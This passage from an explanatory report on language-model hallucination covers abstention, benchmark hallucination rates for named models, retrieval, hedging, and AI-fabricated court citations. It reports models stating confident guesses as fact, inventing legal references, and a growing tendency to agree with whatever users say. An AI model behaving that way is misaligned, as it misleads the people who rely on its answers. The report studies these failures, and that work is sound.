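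The theorem is also only a limited obstacle to abstention. It concerns a final verdict on everything a model can produce, not how often a detector would misjudge individual answers. A model can also withhold a birthday without establishing that it is false. It needs only some indication that it has no information about that person's birthday, which it can have without labelled examples about that person. Pattern-based errors are harder to catch this way. When a model infers that Raul codes in Java because he lives in Paris, the false conclusion may seem as well supported as the true one about French. Labelled examples are more useful in such cases because they can show that the rule fails.

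### Whether caution will be rewarded

Even a reliable way to make models abstain won't help if developers have reasons not to use it. *PhantomBench* cites work showing that models optimized for helpfulness decline to answer less often, even when a question has no answer. A company whose chatbot says "I don't know" to half of all hard questions may also lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot always answers.

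Kalai and colleagues recommend adding open rubrics to the main tests instead of creating more hallucination tests, which leaderboards seldom include. Their results for the two smaller models support this. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini when the question didn't mention scoring, but slightly more accurate when the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty. With open rubrics, a developer whose model abstains in ordinary use would not lose accuracy on the leaderboard.

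It is harder to know what users want, because they rarely say how sure they need a model to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tests without a stated penalty for wrong answers closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained ignores useful intermediate ones, such as an answer that begins "I would guess". Arora and colleagues' model adjusted its caution to a plainly worded instruction, so a hospital could ask for more caution than the makers of a quiz game would. When users give no instruction, the developer has to choose a default, and a more cautious default will withhold more right answers along with the wrong ones.

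## How often current models fabricate

Developers have chosen very different defaults for how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, regularly publishes figures on this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's main test of factual recall, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In 2026, leading models' hallucination rates on this test ranged from 4% to 92%, but these percentages are easy to misread.

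### What the percentage counts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. A rate of 86% therefore doesn't mean 86% of a model's answers are false.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly in April, more than any other model at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). It gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 6. About two in five of its full answers were therefore wrong.

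The table converts other results in the same way. The figures are approximate because most of the published percentages are rounded.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
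| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (revised questions) | 45–66 | 1–2 | 33–53 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest accuracy so far. Its hallucination rate in the table comes from its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. That is 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, though rounding means the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower rate but made nearly twice as many errors, because there were more than twice as many questions it didn't answer correctly.

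A model that knows little can also have a low rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know. A model that always says "I don't know" would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

Small differences between the rates mean little. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5's rate as 55% when the model came out in June, but by September Artificial Analysis put it at 63.6%. This may be because Artificial Analysis had switched to a different model for grading answers, a change it announced in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it also replaced some of the questions, dropping ones that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.2's 79% therefore came from a harder test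 than Fable 5.1's 67%.

### Whether caution costs knowledge

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinates less than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but knows about as much, which suggests that knowledge doesn't require hallucination. Artificial Analysis gives the older model's accuracy as 56% and the newer one's as 55%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for the older model, and the newer one's was 50%. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer.

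Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the fabrication rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. GPT-6 Astra also scored six points higher on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge, so its caution did not come with weaker reasoning.

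GPT-6 Astra's accuracy may still have risen less in this comparison than it would have if the model had kept guessing. It may have learned much more than its predecessor but abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. The lost accuracy is probably small, though. When Kalai and colleagues removed GPT-5-mini's incentive to abstain, fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right.

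By contrast, Anthropic's newer models had higher rates than their predecessors. Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% and Opus 5 had a rate of 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes Opus 5's rate to its tendency to answer more often when unsure. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 also attempted more questions than Opus 5 and had a higher rate than Fable 5. It gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable 5, so its net score was the same. Answering more questions can therefore raise both accuracy and errors in models that already know a lot, as the threshold rule predicts.

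### The lowest rate so far

Gemini 4 Carbon and a related model, Gemini 4 Argon, both have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the revised test. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) adds that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 66%, because a higher accuracy would give it one of the three highest net scores, and Fable 5.2 holds all three at different settings. Carbon therefore gets at least 13 fewer questions right per hundred than Fable 5.2 at its best, and about 10 fewer wrong. We can't tell from these figures how many questions Carbon could have answered correctly but left unanswered.

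Whether that is a good exchange depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth, Fable 5.2 comes out ahead. At a penalty of 9, the highest that Kalai and colleagues tried, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than if it had abstained on everything. Carbon would score at least 24. (Neither model knew of such a penalty, and Fable 5.2 might guess less if it did.)

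Carbon's low rate did not come with weak reasoning, either. At its highest effort setting, it scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and behind only GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which also lead in factual accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable 5.2's score as 65 and the median for comparable models as 40. Avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the index, so it added at most five points to Carbon's score. However, the 4% rate is for Carbon's medium setting, so the two results do not describe exactly the same system.

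### A year of progress

When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% of the questions right and nearly as many wrong. The best score rose to 40 with Fable 5 in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and to 67 with Fable 5.2 in November.

Most of this progress at Anthropic came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 makes about a third as many errors as Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it doesn't answer a question correctly, it is no less likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Google's latest models have reduced errors mainly by abstaining more often. In a set of Artificial Analysis results from around the time of GPT-5.5, the lowest rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. Carbon's rate is less than a quarter of that.

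Developers can therefore reduce errors by building larger or better-trained models that know more facts, which has no obvious drawback for users except the price. But a model can't learn facts missing from its training data, so it has to abstain on those or look them up.

### Long answers and conversations

Abstention is easiest on a short factual question, because the model makes one decision about one fact. In a long answer, it has to make that decision for every statement. If each statement in a 30-statement answer has an independent 98% chance of being true, the answer has only a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing no errors.

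*HalluHard* (2026) tested such answers in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions, the same model was wrong on only 30% of questions without search, partly because it declined to answer a third of them.

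The two tests count different things, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder conversations are. *HalluHard* also uses deliberately difficult questions, and Opus 4.5 is now a year old. Its successors know far more and may do much better. But there are reasons to expect conversations to remain harder than single questions, since references accumulate as a conversation goes on and a mistake in an early answer can carry over into later ones. The turn's position in the conversation, the model's size and how much it reasoned all significantly affected hallucination rates.

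A long answer can also be good in every other respect and still contain a falsehood. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a document that meets every criterion now gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination.

### Looking things up

Web search, a form of retrieval, roughly halved Opus 4.5's errors. In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and puts passages from them into the model's prompt, so the model can answer from those passages instead of from what its parameters store. Retrieval works as an outside memory, somewhat like the "notebook" in Sun and colleagues' simulation, and gets around both the storage bound and gaps in the training data.

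Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* likewise reports that search tools improve accuracy, but Opus 4.5 still hallucinated in nearly a third of cases with search. Some errors must remain because the search finds nothing useful or returns a page that contains errors. Others occur even when the right page is in the prompt.

*HalluHard* counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference fails, for example because the cited source doesn't exist, or if the source exists but doesn't support the claim. Search should help most with reference failures, since the model can copy the title of a page it has just found, but it does less to ensure that the page supports the claim. Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is an error similar to that of the people who placed the brown couch in the wrong scene, except that here anyone can check the original.

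Summaries isolate this kind of error because the model has the whole document and doesn't need to search. Voss cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara on which GPT-5.4 hallucinated in 7% of simple summaries and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.3%. Voss also describes an October 2026 study by the firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked chatbot services got citations wrong more often than answers, so a citation doesn't always mean that an answer is reliable.

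A source can also be accurate but out of date, or apply to a different place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several stated rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The second error is pattern-based, and a search that returns only the English rule might even encourage it. The remedy is to search for exceptions, but a model will do so only if it has some indication that they exist.

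### Invented references

Invented references to books and articles were once among the best-known hallucinations, but they have nearly vanished from the newest models, according to a Stanford study that Gubailovsky (2026) describes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). The researchers chose 50 widely cited quirks that papers had reported between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

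Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, after an average of about 16 months. For example, current models almost always count the letters in "strawberry" correctly, which even strong models once got wrong. Three problems had worsened, including the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

This fits Kalai and Vempala's conclusion that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. But the study does not show that models have generally stopped inventing them. Developers know the famous prompts and may have trained their models on similar ones, and requests for obscure court rulings are harder than requests for well-known papers.

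Courts still receive filings with invented references. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 American cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight made-up quotations. The increase does not contradict the Stanford study, because the tracker counts incidents rather than the share of references that are false. Its count rises when more lawyers use chatbots or when judges check more carefully. Many of the lawyers may also have used older models.

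### Guesses that sound like knowledge

A wrong answer does less harm if it includes a hedge such as "I think" or "it might be". The five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested included no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only about 2% of all the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", so most of the unhedged ones were worded as plain statements of fact.

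Sadi and colleagues found that the models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference is too small to help a reader much. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would reduce the share of wrong answers only from about 44% to 40%, and would lose some right answers too.

The models also didn't hedge much more when a question left out a necessary name and they had to guess what it was about. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

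These figures may make current chatbots look worse than they are. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which could discourage them from adding qualifications, and ran them with as little reasoning as possible. None of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026. But the results show that a model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is guessing. GPT-5-mini's abstentions suggest that a model can still have useful information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.
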